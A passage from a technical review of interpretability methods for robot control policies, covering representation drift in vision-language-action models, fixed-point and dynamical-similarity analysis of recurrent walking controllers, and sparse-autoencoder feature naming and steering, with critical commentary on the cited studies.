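| 1–15 | above 0.999 |
| 16–28 | 0.997 falling to 0.980 |
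| 31 (last) | 0.917–0.938 |

Versions of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on different suites were more alike, with similarities of 0.973 to 0.992 in the last layer. The type of action output therefore seems to affect the late layers more than the choice of tasks does.

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the early and middle layers intact, but the cosine between two average activations is a weak test of that. Suppose each activation is the sum of a vector shared by all images and an image-specific part that averages to zero. Fine-tuning could scramble every image-specific part and the cosine would still be 1. CKA subtracts the average first, so it would detect the scrambling. Running both measures on the same images would show whether the early layers are unchanged.

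### Choosing layers by their similarity

CKA can also compare neighbouring layers of one network. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) uses these scores to decide which layers to remove before fine-tuning the rest. The method passes a small set of training episodes through the model once and calculates CKA between each layer and the one before it. Consecutive layers whose scores exceed a threshold form a block. The method always keeps the first layer of each block and removes the highest-scoring layers among the others until it reaches the chosen number.

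For example, suppose layers 2 to 6 have scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.80, 0.995 and 0.97, and the threshold is 0.95. The blocks are layers 1–3 and 4–6, so layers 1 and 4 stay. If the aim is to remove two layers, layers 5 and 2 go.

The paper reports that removing up to half the layers of models such as π0 and GR00T N1.5 cut training time by 40% to 50%, and that the smaller models matched or exceeded the success rates of the full models. With only 10% of the LIBERO data, the success rate rose from 77.7% to 84.6%, perhaps because a smaller network overfits less.

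The removed layers may still have contributed to the policy. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers usually look alike, and CKA can stay high even when a small update matters for the gripper. Layers further apart can also be similar. Grant and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.79 between layers 5 and 11 of π0.5's action expert, against 0.02 after shuffling the rows. Fine-tuning after the removal can also repair damage. The layer-removal paper uses high similarity only to find candidates, and uses the success rate after fine-tuning to confirm the choice.

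### A nearest-neighbour test of the backbone

Drift scores measure how far a representation has moved, but not whether the move helped. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested how useful the backbone's representation was by using it to select actions without the action head. They stored activations from LIBERO demonstrations together with the action chunks that followed. During a run, they looked up the eight stored frames of the same task whose image-token activations were closest to the current ones, and the robot carried out a weighted average of those frames' action chunks. If frames with similar activations require similar actions, the robot should succeed.

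The researchers ran the test with each backbone before and after LIBERO fine-tuning. They also used LIBERO-Plus, which varies the camera views, lighting, layouts and other aspects of the same tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Backbone | LIBERO, before → after | LIBERO-Plus, before → after | Full policy on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.4 → 81.8 | 60.5 → 65.7 | 85.5 |
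| MolmoAct2 | 78.6 → 91.4 | 52.6 → 81.0 | 82.6 |
| VLA-JEPA | 84.0 → 83.0 | 49.3 → 65.7 | 74.0 |
| Evo-1 | 62.1 → 87.1 | 35.5 → 72.6 | 71.4 |
| X-VLA | 83.3 → 88.6 | 62.4 → 78.1 | 64.5 |
| π0 | 86.9 → 17.9 | 56.7 → 2.4 | 42.9 |
| SmolVLA | 76.3 → 86.5 | 45.0 → 69.3 | 27.9 |
| π0-FAST | 86.6 → 95.0 | 58.3 → 74.0 | 25.7 |

Fine-tuning improved five of the eight backbones on LIBERO and seven on LIBERO-Plus. The exception on LIBERO-Plus was π0, whose activations collapsed into one cluster per task. A frame's nearest neighbours still came from the same task, but often from a different point in it. The typical difference in progress between a frame and its nearest neighbour from another demonstration grew from 0.028 to 0.052 of an episode.

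The full π0 policy still succeeded in 71.9% of ordinary LIBERO runs, so the information it needed must have survived somewhere. The test uses a coarse average of the image tokens at one layer, while π0's action expert reads from the whole backbone and also receives the robot's joint positions. Like CKA, the test tends to miss low-variance directions, which the action expert may rely on. The π0 result therefore shows damage to the local arrangement of these averaged activations, but it doesn't establish that the policy lost knowledge.

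For SmolVLA and π0-FAST, retrieval from the fine-tuned backbone did far better on LIBERO-Plus than the full policy. Grachev and colleagues take this as a sign that the action head doesn't use everything the backbone encodes. As a baseline for the backbones, however, a small image-recognition network with no robot training reached 75.5% on LIBERO-Plus with the same kind of retrieval, higher than all but two of the fine-tuned backbones in the table.

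The researchers also propose a cheaper measure that needs no rollouts, called local action consistency:

LAC = 1 − (mean squared action distance to the nearest frames)/(mean squared action distance to all frames of the same task)

If the first distance is 0.2 and the second is 1.0, LAC is 0.8. LAC was 0.55 for the fine-tuned π0 and between 0.76 and 0.88 for every other representation tested. It is useful for detecting a badly damaged backbone but didn't reliably rank representations of similar quality.

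### Does staying close to the pretrained model help?

Many researchers want to limit drift because they expect the original vision-language model's knowledge to help a robot in unfamiliar situations. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) give an example of what can go wrong. They trained a policy to pick up a green mug. When they asked for the pink mug beside it, the arm still reached for the green one 90% of the time.

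Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs it on the same images and text as the model being trained. The anchoring loss is the mean squared difference between the two models' activations, averaged over all image and text tokens and all layers. It is stricter than CKA because it also counts rotations of the activations as drift. The loss doesn't cover the extra tokens that collect information for the action head, so the model can store new control information there.

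The researchers compared several ways of training the same small VLA. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions, swaps objects and moves them to new positions. The figures are again success rates in per cent.

| Training method | LIBERO-PRO | Moved objects only | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0 | 2.3 | 85.1 |
| Frozen backbone | 43.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 64.9 | 11.6 | 86.3 |
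| Anchoring plus direction words | 71.9 | 22.6 | 90.3 |

A frozen backbone preserves the pretrained model perfectly, but it did worst on both benchmarks, so similarity to the pretrained model doesn't predict generalisation by itself. The backbone also has to learn something about control, and moderate limits on drift seem to work better than freezing it or letting it drift freely. Takagi's result suggests one reason why anchoring activations might work better than a penalty on weights, since small changes to the weights can still produce large changes in representation.

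However, the comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring, because the full method also trains the backbone to name the direction the arm should move, such as "left" or "up". This training could account for part of the gain. Even with both additions, the robot failed in more than three quarters of the runs with moved objects.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) limits drift only during broad robot pretraining, when it freezes the vision encoder and the lower half of the language model's layers. It then unfreezes everything for the final task. The paper attributes a 3.7% gain on LIBERO-Plus to this schedule. It also reports that a backbone trained with one type of action head worked well with a new head of that type but poorly with others. What the backbone learns for control can therefore depend on the type of head used in training, and comparing the backbone with the original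 vision-language model would not reveal this.

It is also unclear how often drift causes a policy to fail. Dalal and colleagues conclude from the mug test that fine-tuning erased colour information from the backbone, but the arm would behave the same way if the backbone still distinguished the mugs and the action head did not use that information. Other researchers had attributed π0.5's failures when objects move to drift in the vision encoder. Grant and colleagues could still decode the relevant information with probes, so they favour the explanation that the policy retains the information but does not use it.

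Probing the fine-tuned backbone for the colour of the requested mug would help separate these explanations. To test the effect of drift itself, researchers could train several copies of a policy that differ only in the weight of the anchoring loss, measure each copy's CKA with the original model, and check whether copies with higher CKA succeed more often on moved objects.

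## Analysing recurrent controllers as dynamical systems

CKA ignores the order of time steps, so shuffling the rows of both activation matrices in the same way doesn't change the score. It therefore misses how a controller with memory calculates each hidden state from the previous one. Two walking controllers could trace the same loop of activity in undisturbed runs, yet after a shove one might return to the loop while the other drifts away and the robot falls. To tell them apart, the analyst has to study how each network updates its activity from one step to the next.

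### Fixed points and eigenvalues

A recurrent network updates its state h using the previous state and the current input x:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The analyst holds the input at a constant value x\*. A fixed point is then a state h\* that the network's update F maps to itself, so h\* = F(h\*, x\*). To find fixed points, analysts usually start from many different states and use gradient descent to minimise ‖F(h, x\*) − h‖². They count searches that end in nearly the same place as one fixed point. The search can miss some fixed points, so the number found is a lower bound.

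Close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the network:

hₜ − h\* ≈ J(hₜ₋₁ − h\*)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. Each step multiplies a disturbance along an eigenvector of J by the corresponding eigenvalue. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, a disturbance halves after ln 0.5/ln 0.9 = 6.6 steps, which is about 0.13 seconds at 50 steps a second. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, it doubles in about 0.15 seconds. If an eigenvalue is complex, the disturbance rotates as it grows or shrinks. A rotation of 14.4° per step would complete two cycles a second.

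If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, nearby states move towards the fixed point, which is then called an attractor. A saddle point has some eigenvalues with magnitudes above 1 and others below, so states approach it along some directions and move away along others. An eigenvalue with a magnitude close to 1 lets a disturbance persist, which can serve as memory.

Eigenvalues describe how a disturbance behaves in the long run, but it can grow before it decays. If J has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8), its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so every disturbance eventually decays. Yet a disturbance of size 1 in the second coordinate grows to about 1.8 after two steps. Temporary growth like this might be enough to make a robot fall.

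The fixed points may also depend on which constant input is chosen. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* keeps the inputs that define the task condition and sets time-varying inputs to zero. For a walking robot, an analyst could hold the speed command at 2 metres per second and the sensor readings at either zero or their averages.

### A robust and a fragile walking controller

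Rush and colleagues applied this procedure to LSTM controllers for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They trained one controller by backpropagating errors through 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) and another through 4 (80 milliseconds). A third controller had no memory. They trained two versions of each controller, one with random pushes and one without.

To test the controllers, the researchers pushed walking robots sideways for 100 or 200 milliseconds, using 100 simulated robots per setting. The controller without memory did best among those trained without pushes. Among those trained with pushes, the 16-step controller did best, reliably recovering from forces of 3 to 3.5 times body weight, depending on the direction. The 4-step controller recovered from 1.5 to 2.5 times body weight and did worse than the controller without memory.

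The researchers then set all sensory input to zero and searched for fixed points.

| | 16-step controller | 4-step controller |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors | 2 | 2 |
| Marginally stable points | 0 | 1 |
| Saddle points | 1 | 4 |
| Total fixed points | 3 | 7 |
| Behaviour when told to stand, with zero sensory input | Balances without stepping | Steps in place |

In the robust controller, the three points lie inside the loop that its activity traces during walking. With zero input, activity near them spiralled into the two attractors. This suggests that the network doesn't sustain a walking rhythm without input, and that the rhythm depends on feedback from the body, a non-zero speed command, or both.

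Rush and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the network responds during walking. The first principal component is the direction in which the recurrent state varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researchers calculated the components from walks at 0.8 to 2 metres per second, then displaced the recurrent state along one component at a time while the robot walked at 2 metres per second.

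Displacing the activity along its current direction of motion shifted the timing of the gait. The same displacement had almost no effect later, when the activity was moving at right angles to it. Activity returned to its normal pattern in less than half a gait cycle. Displacements along the leading components caused larger responses, which also spread to other components, while a displacement along the fourth component had little effect.

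Rush and colleagues see this as evidence of structured, low-dimensional dynamics like those that neuroscientists have found in primates. The timing result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because any stable repeating cycle should behave similarly. A push along the cycle leads to another state of normal walking and needs no correction, whereas a push off the cycle dies away. The different effects of the leading and fourth components support the low-dimensional explanation more specifically.

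### What two trained networks can support

The robustness tests ran 20,400 trials on only six trained networks. The trials measure each network's robustness accurately, but they can't show that longer error signals generally lead to fewer fixed points, or that fewer fixed points make a robot more stable. Fixed points were compared between only two networks, and another random seed might reverse the result.

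Training five networks of each kind would give stronger evidence. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten networks are labelled 16-step, so if every 16-step network had fewer fixed points than every 4-step one, the two-sided p-value would be 2/252, or about 0.008. Even then, training length could affect robustness through something other than the fixed points.

Rush and colleagues also say in their abstract that fragile robots kept walking when their recurrent state was set to zero, which they attribute to these robots relying more on sensory input. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, got the opposite result with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Their controller has 3,609 recurrent values. It normally succeeded in 19 of 21 conditions, but when they reset those values to zero before every step, the robot failed in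 every condition, each time within 1.3 seconds.

The humanoid may have fallen because its commands were too weak, so the failure doesn't establish that it needed information about the past. Each of its units moves only part of the way towards a new value at each step, by a fraction between 0.15 and 0.71. If the state restarts from zero every time, the units never reach their usual levels, which could weaken the commands. Resetting the state to its average during walking would better separate the two explanations. The study is also a preprint about a single trained network whose training records are unavailable.

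### Loops of activity during walking

Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, examined the shape of the loops in a similar ANYmal controller. They used a measure from motor neuroscience called tangling:

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋₜ − ẋₜ′‖²/(‖xₜ − xₜ′‖² + ε)

Here x is the network's state, ẋ is its velocity, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tangling is high when two nearly identical states lead in different directions. Where a figure eight crosses itself, the two positions are the same but the velocities might differ by 2 units, so with ε = 0.1, Q is 4/0.1 = 40. If the two strands are 2 units apart in a third dimension, Q falls to 4/4.1, or about 1. Low tangling makes a recurrent network less sensitive to noise, because a small error in the state doesn't switch it to a different path.

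Tangling was lower in the LSTM's 128 cell values than in the twelve joint torques. During forward walking, the cell values traced a smooth ellipse and the torques a figure eight. Faster walking stretched the ellipse but kept its shape. After a push, one robot's recurrent state returned to the loop within one to two gait cycles. Primate motor cortex also shows low tangling, but monkeys' cortical activity rotated in the same direction for forward and backward cycling, whereas the robot's LSTM activity rotated in opposite directions for forward and backward walking.

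The number of dimensions may explain some of the difference in tangling, since a path is less likely to pass close to itself in 128 dimensions than in twelve. An untrained LSTM given the same observations would be a useful baseline.

A periodic input can also produce a loop in a network that generates no rhythm itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, therefore treat the policy and its environment as one system. They studied agents that repeated the same maze or video game level and kept their memory between attempts. The agents' hidden states settled into loops. To test stability, the researchers ran pairs of rollouts that started a tiny distance δ₀ apart and measured the average growth rate of the gap:

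λ ≈ (1/K) ln(δ_K/δ₀)

A gap that shrinks to 0.9 times its size at each step gives λ = −0.105. Over 1,000 steps, λ was mostly negative for trained agents and positive for randomly initialised ones. Li and colleagues note that they haven't verified their findings in continuous control tasks, where there may be no repeated episodes to drive a cycle.

### Different geometry, similar dynamics

Fixed points can reveal similarities between networks that CKA misses. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* compared 2,880 networks per task, covering four architectures. The networks grouped by architecture under CKA, but their fixed points were much more alike. In one task, a network had to remember three binary signals. A typical solution had eight attractors, one for each combination of signal values, with saddle points between them that directed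 activity to the right one. Graphs of which fixed points led to which barely differed between architectures. In a task that required adding up a signal over time, however, the fixed points still varied with the activation function.

This graph comparison requires each network to have the same number of fixed points, so it couldn't compare Rush and colleagues' two controllers. The memory task also practically requires eight stable states, while walking has no such requirement. Controllers that walk equally well may therefore differ more in their fixed points than networks that solve the memory task do.

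Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues avoid the search for fixed points in *Beyond Geometry* (2023). Their method, dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), has three steps. It combines each recorded state with earlier ones, which helps a linear rule describe nonlinear activity. It then fits a matrix A that predicts the next set of values from the current one. Finally, it compares the matrices of two networks:

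d = min over C of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

C can be any rotation or reflection. Suppose A₁ has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and A₂ has the same numbers in the opposite order. Swapping the axes makes the matrices identical, so the distance is 0. If both diagonal entries of A₂ are instead 0.9, the distance is 0.4, because disturbances in one direction last much longer under A₂ than under A₁.

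Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks trained on the three-signal memory task. A geometric measure separated the architectures, while DSA gave distances near zero. They also tested three kinds of noisy network whose inputs made their average paths indistinguishable, and DSA distinguished them. The analyst has to choose how many earlier states to include, and can use the fitted rule's accuracy on held-out data as a guide. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 for the memory task, while *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) used 33 at intervals of six steps.

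Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) prove in *Beyond DSA* that DSA can report a large distance between two descriptions of the same system, and a small distance between systems that no relabelling of states would make equivalent. The first error can occur because the two descriptions may differ by a stretch or skew, which no rotation can undo. Their alternative considers only alignments that correspond to a relabelling of states. They tested it on simple equations for which the family of possible relabellings was known. An analyst wouldn't know this family for a robot controller.

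### Separating the controller from its inputs

DSA also assumes that a network runs without outside input, but a robot's sensors drive its controller at every step. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *InputDSA*, describe an extension that fits two matrices, A for the network's own dynamics and B for the effect of the input u:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ

They applied it to simulated flies trained by reinforcement learning to track an odour to its source. Among 15 agents, the five best and five worst differed in their input-driven dynamics but not significantly in their own dynamics. Inputs also had a stronger effect on the successful agents' recurrent states.

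Closed-loop data make A and B hard to separate. Suppose a network follows xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.4uₜ, and its sensor reading uₜ always equals its state xₜ. The recorded states would then fit xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ, with no input, equally well. Varying the inputs independently of the state makes it possible to distinguish A from B. With an artificial network, the analyst can also calculate the derivatives of F with respect to the state and the input directly, because the weights are known.

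*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (Mai and Clarke, 2026) applies the method to 100 controllers for simulated locomotion. Each had a fixed recurrent network, called a reservoir, and a trained policy that read from it. The ten best controllers had similar dynamics even when their wiring differed, while the dynamics of the ten worst varied more. Mai and Clarke conclude that successful agents converge on shared dynamics because the task requires them.

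But training never changed the reservoirs' recurrent weights, so it can't have made their own dynamics converge. Successful robots also move similarly, so they receive similar inputs, which could make the fitted matrices look alike. Feeding the same recorded observations to every reservoir would test this. Each reservoir had only one training run, so some of the failures may be due to chance. The researchers also had to use a simpler fitting method because the one designed for partly observed systems became numerically unstable, with some distances above a million.

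### Policies without a recurrent state

Many current policies have no recurrent state to analyse. Some walking controllers use frame stacking, which gives the network several past observations at once, partly because recurrent networks are harder to train. OpenVLA chooses each action from the current image and instruction. The denoising steps in π0.5 form a sequence, but the update rule changes from step to step and there are only ten steps, so fixed points would have little meaning.

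Li and colleagues' stability test can still be adapted to these policies. An analyst can run two simulated rollouts with the same random noise, shift the can's starting position by a millimetre in one of them, and measure whether the robot's paths converge or separate. The result depends on both the policy and the robot's surroundings, so if the paths separate, the analyst can't tell from this test whether the network or the physics of the grasp is the cause.

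## Finding features without labels

A probe can find only the features an analyst thought to look for. If nobody labels the moments when an object slips in the gripper, no probe will reveal that a policy detects slipping. With other methods, analysts start from the network's neurons or directions in its activations and then work out what each one represents.

### Reading neurons through the vocabulary

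Every transformer layer has a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and adds its result to the residual stream. The result is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + …

The weight aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for input x. The vector wᵢ, called the neuron's value vector, is the same for every input, so an analyst can study it without running the robot.

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation with that word's vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) scores words in the same way, but uses each neuron's value vector in place of the final activation. The words with the highest scores suggest what the neuron promotes. For one neuron in π0, the top ten included "tough", "strength" and "toughest".

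To find out whether robot training destroys such associations, the researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0 was built on. They counted a neuron as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 words had something in common. The proportion of meaningful neurons was similar in the two models. Four in 30 is a lenient standard, and scoring random vectors the same way would show how often people find a pattern by chance.

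Action tokens appeared among the neurons' top words at every layer, most often in the last. Häon and colleagues estimate that robot training devoted less than a quarter of the neurons to predicting actions. Fine-tuning π0-FAST on DROID mostly changed which action tokens the neurons promoted. Words from DROID's instructions became only 1.2 times as common as before.

The method compares neurons' value vectors with word vectors, so it needs a backbone with a vocabulary. OpenVLA and π0-FAST output tokens, so both have word vectors of the same length as their value vectors. The action expert in π0.5 outputs continuous motion from activations 1,024 numbers wide, and it has no word vectors of that length. The PaliGemma backbone in π0.5 keeps its vocabulary, but if robot training no longer uses the word outputs, that training does nothing to keep the value vectors aligned with the word vectors.

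Grant and colleagues applied a similar projection to that backbone. They linked 25.8% of neurons to motion verbs at layer 0 and 40.3% at layer 17, while the share linked to objects fell from 22.3% to 17.7%. They interpret this as a progression across layers from what the model observes to what it should do. However, their five categories cover 97% of the neurons at layer 17, so the procedure probably assigns most neurons to the nearest category even when the match is weak.

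### Raising "fast", "slow" and "low" neurons

Word associations don't prove that a neuron affects movement, so Häon and colleagues tested for an effect by setting the activations of a chosen group of neurons to a constant α, whatever the input. They picked some groups by hand. For others, they averaged the vectors of each neuron's top five words, clustered neurons with similar averages, and took the cluster closest to a target word such as "up".

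In simulation, they steered OpenVLA on ten long tasks, using groups of 10 or 20 neurons and α from 2 to 20. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" groups than with "slow" ones. The effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so in at least one comparison the gripper apparently moved slightly less with the "fast" group. Because both policies were edited, the comparison also can't show whether the "fast" groups sped the robot up or the "slow" groups slowed it down.

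For "up", the average displacement along the y axis was 0.098 when the researchers edited neurons throughout the network, 0.086 when they edited only the later half of the layers and 0.007 when they edited only the earlier half. LIBERO's simulator normally uses z for height, so it is unclear whether the arm rose.

The tests on a real UR5 arm are more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned π0-FAST on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. The robot carried the penguin low in a third of them, at medium height in another third and high in the rest. Every demonstration used the same instruction, so the training data never paired the word "low" with a low path. During new runs, the researchers set the activations of six neurons with "low" among their top words to 10.

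These runs had the lowest paths of any condition, with ten runs per condition. Six random neurons had little effect, and adding "low" to the instruction had less effect than the selected neurons did. In a second task, neurons for "slow" and "safe" gave the smallest movements. Neurons for "high" and "fast" changed little, which the researchers suggest may be because the model already represented its usual motion as high and fast.

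A generally weakened policy might also produce low, slow movement. The random neurons help rule this out, but the researchers used only one random set per task. The speed test also didn't run in a closed loop. At each step, the robot carried out the unedited policy's action while the researchers calculated what the edited versions would have done. The result shows that the edit produced smaller commands from the same states, not that a steered robot would finish the task more slowly.

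Some neurons were also less specific than their labels. One "low" neuron had "high" among its top words, and another had "medium" and "high", so these neurons may relate to height in general.

### Matching neurons to rules in small controllers

A walking controller's inputs are named measurements, so an analyst can describe a neuron in terms of them by fitting a decision tree that predicts its activation from the observation. Each split in the tree tests one measurement, and each path through the tree gives a rule. For example, a neuron's activation might average 0.8 when the body tilts left by more than 5° and the left front knee bends by more than 40°.

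Häon and colleagues cite *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) as an early example of linking a network to logic rules, and note that the policy it examined was small. In a network with 128 hidden units, an analyst can read a shallow decision tree for each unit. A deep tree can memorise its training data, so its predictions need checking on held-out episodes.

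The rules can use only the measurements that the analyst supplies, and individual pixels are poor measurements for this purpose. When two joints move together, the decision tree may split on either one, so a rule can include a joint that the neuron doesn't depend on. Changing one joint's value at a time in the recorded input and recomputing the neuron's activation would show which joint it depends on.

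### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpreting neurons one by one works best when each neuron represents one property, which is often not the case. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in activation space that partly overlaps with others, an arrangement called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions from recorded activations.

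Grant and colleagues use this version:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a learned offset b from the activation h, then takes the dot product of the result with each row of W, which is one feature's direction. TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. The second line, the decoder, adds the kept directions together, each scaled by its value. In Grant and colleagues' SAEs, k is 64 and there are four or eight times as many features as numbers in h.

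Suppose a layer has two units, b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For h = (3, 4), the dot products are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the third feature, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one feature describes h exactly when it would otherwise take both units.

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + (1/32)‖r − Wᵀz_dead‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second gives a training signal to dead features, which have stopped being active for any input. It uses the 512 strongest dead features to predict r = h − ĥ, the part of h that the active features did not reconstruct.

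*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design with a separate decoder matrix. Its dictionary for π0.5's backbone has 2,048 features, no more than the layer has dimensions, because larger dictionaries contained many more dead features. A dictionary of that size can't fully undo superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has dimensions. The strongest features reappeared when the researchers trained SAEs from different random seeds.

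Swann and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis, but they say on their project page that its components did not correspond to episodes, tasks or stages of a task. Activations can vary a lot along a direction that does not represent any single concept.

### Naming features from video and events

To name features, Swann and colleagues pick a random episode and plot its 50 to 100 most active features under the camera frames. If a feature peaks during a grasp, for instance, they search the whole dataset for the ten episodes in which it is most active and check whether it peaks during grasps there too.

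They examined 120 features this way and could interpret 95 of them, or 79%. The share ranged from 70% to 90% across the sampled layers. Because people are good at finding patterns in short videos, a useful baseline would be the share of random directions that seem interpretable to someone who doesn't know which are random and which are features.

Jin and colleagues instead tie features to events such as grasp and release. An analyst can find each grasp from the gripper's recorded opening, then compare a feature's activity around those moments with its activity elsewhere in the same episodes. If the feature is active in 90% of the windows around grasps and 10% of the others, the analyst has measurable evidence for calling it a grasp feature. But as with probes, a feature that only tracks elapsed time could also score well. Episodes in which the gripper closes on nothing help the analyst tell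 whether a feature tracks the gripper closing or the robot holding something.

According to Grant and colleagues' summary, suppressing event-aligned features lowered the success rates of both OpenVLA and π0.5. This shows that the features affect performance, but showing that the effect depends on their link to the event would require a comparison with suppressing other, equally active features.

Grant and colleagues use task descriptions to name features. To find features for a concept such as "bowl", they compare tasks that involve a bowl with tasks that don't:

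score = d × frequency

Here d is the difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation, and frequency is the share of samples in which the feature is active. A feature with d = 2 that is active in 5% of samples scores 0.1, and one with d = 0.8 that is active in 50% scores 0.4. Weighting by frequency favours features that an intervention can affect often.

Deleting a single feature chosen this way had no effect for 92% of concept and task combinations in OpenVLA-OFT, 54% in π0.5 and 28% in SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues suggest that several features carry the same concept, so the others can make up for a missing one. Some features may also be misnamed.

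### General and memorised features

Some features respond to the same event in many scenes, and others are active in only one or two. Swann and colleagues call the first kind general and the second memorised. To sort thousands of features automatically, they calculate four numbers for each:

- coverage c, the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active
- onset count o, how often it switches on in an episode where it is active
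- magnitude m, its average peak activation in those episodes
- run length l, how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the episode

They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand and fitted a logistic regression. For LIBERO, the result was

p(general) = 1/(1 + e^−s), with s = −4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52m − 0.36l

A second fit for DROID gave different coefficients. Features with a probability below one half count as memorised.

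| Policy and data | Active features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that most features match memorised demonstrations, and that larger, more varied datasets lead to more general features. The classifier reproduced all 30 hand labels for LIBERO and 29 of 30 for DROID when it predicted each label from the others. These results are less impressive than they sound because the researchers left out ambiguous features and assigned the labels after looking at coverage and onset counts, the same numbers the classifier used to predict them.

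The formula also has a blind spot. One LIBERO feature is active only at the start of an episode, when the arm is in its home position. It appears in 73% of episodes, whatever the scene, and the researchers consider it general. But it switches on once per episode, so o = 1, and with m = 0.037 and l = 0.127 its probability is only 0.27. Even a feature that switched on once in every episode would have a probability of about 0.38 unless its activation were unusually strong. (These figures also conflict with the paper's rule that a feature must exceed 0.1 to switch on, since this one has an average peak of 0.037. Anyone reusing the metrics should check the threshold in the code.)

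The comparison between datasets is less certain because each dataset has its own classifier. A feature with an onset count of 1.5, a coverage of 0.5, a run length of 0.1 and a very small magnitude has a 0.38 probability of being general under the LIBERO formula and 0.60 under the DROID formula, so it would be classed as memorised in one dataset and general in the other. Treating the datasets differently has some justification, because a feature that appears in half of DROID's 1,545 tasks is more general than one that appears in half of LIBERO's 40. But the drop from 97% to 89% is partly due to the difference between the classifiers.

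"Memorised" may also be too strong. A feature that is active in one kitchen shows that the network's activations differ in that kitchen, not that the policy has stored a sequence of movements from it. Swann and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens, most of which are image patches, so the scene's appearance probably dominates their data. Training an SAE on the original PaliGemma, with the same images and averaging, would show how many scene-specific features exist before any robot training. The researchers did train an SAE on the separate SigLIP image encoder. It lacked the short bursts of activity at grasps and placements, so those at least seem to come from later processing.

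They also tried using the metrics to monitor training. The median probability of being general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 in a model trained with knowledge insulation, which π0.6 also uses to shield its backbone. The differences are small, and the researchers say the idea needs more rigorous testing.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses the four metrics, along with three others, to compare VLAs with world-action models, which also represent imagined future states. It fits a new classifier to features that people have checked by hand. Each SAE has its own dictionary, so such a comparison can show that one model has more features of a certain kind, but it can't match individual features across models.

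### Steering with single features

To test whether a named feature affects behaviour, Swann and colleagues added its direction v to the activation of every token:

h ← h + αv

The researchers steered π0.5 with individual features from the tenth time step to the end of each run. One feature in layer 5 of the model's backbone is normally active when the gripper is directly above an object, just before a grasp. Steering with it in three LIBERO tasks made the robot approach the object and hover over it without picking it up. A second feature is normally active while the robot carries something, and grows stronger near the destination. Steering with it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In the soup task, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

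These results fit the names well, and an edit that just broke the policy would be unlikely to produce them. But the demonstrations cover only a handful of tasks and were chosen from the clearest features. Swann and colleagues say that many features with clean activation patterns had little or no predictable effect. Their March 2026 paper covers only simulation, but Grant and colleagues say a later version includes an experiment that steered which object a real DROID arm picked up when it had no instruction.

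In much of their work, Grant and colleagues multiplied a feature's value instead of adding a direction. If TopK has set a feature to zero, multiplying it by ten leaves it at zero. Multiplication can therefore strengthen or weaken what the policy already represents, but only addition can introduce something new.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Swann and colleagues steered with random SAE features at eight layers of π0.5 and measured how far the gripper moved from its usual path. The effect was largest in the first layer of the action expert, fell sharply in later ones, and was exactly zero in the last backbone layer. The expert reads information that each backbone layer computes from its own input, so probably nothing uses the last layer's output. Even if an SAE found a clear "grasp" feature there, steering it would not change the robot's motion.

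### Accurate reconstructions that make the robot fail

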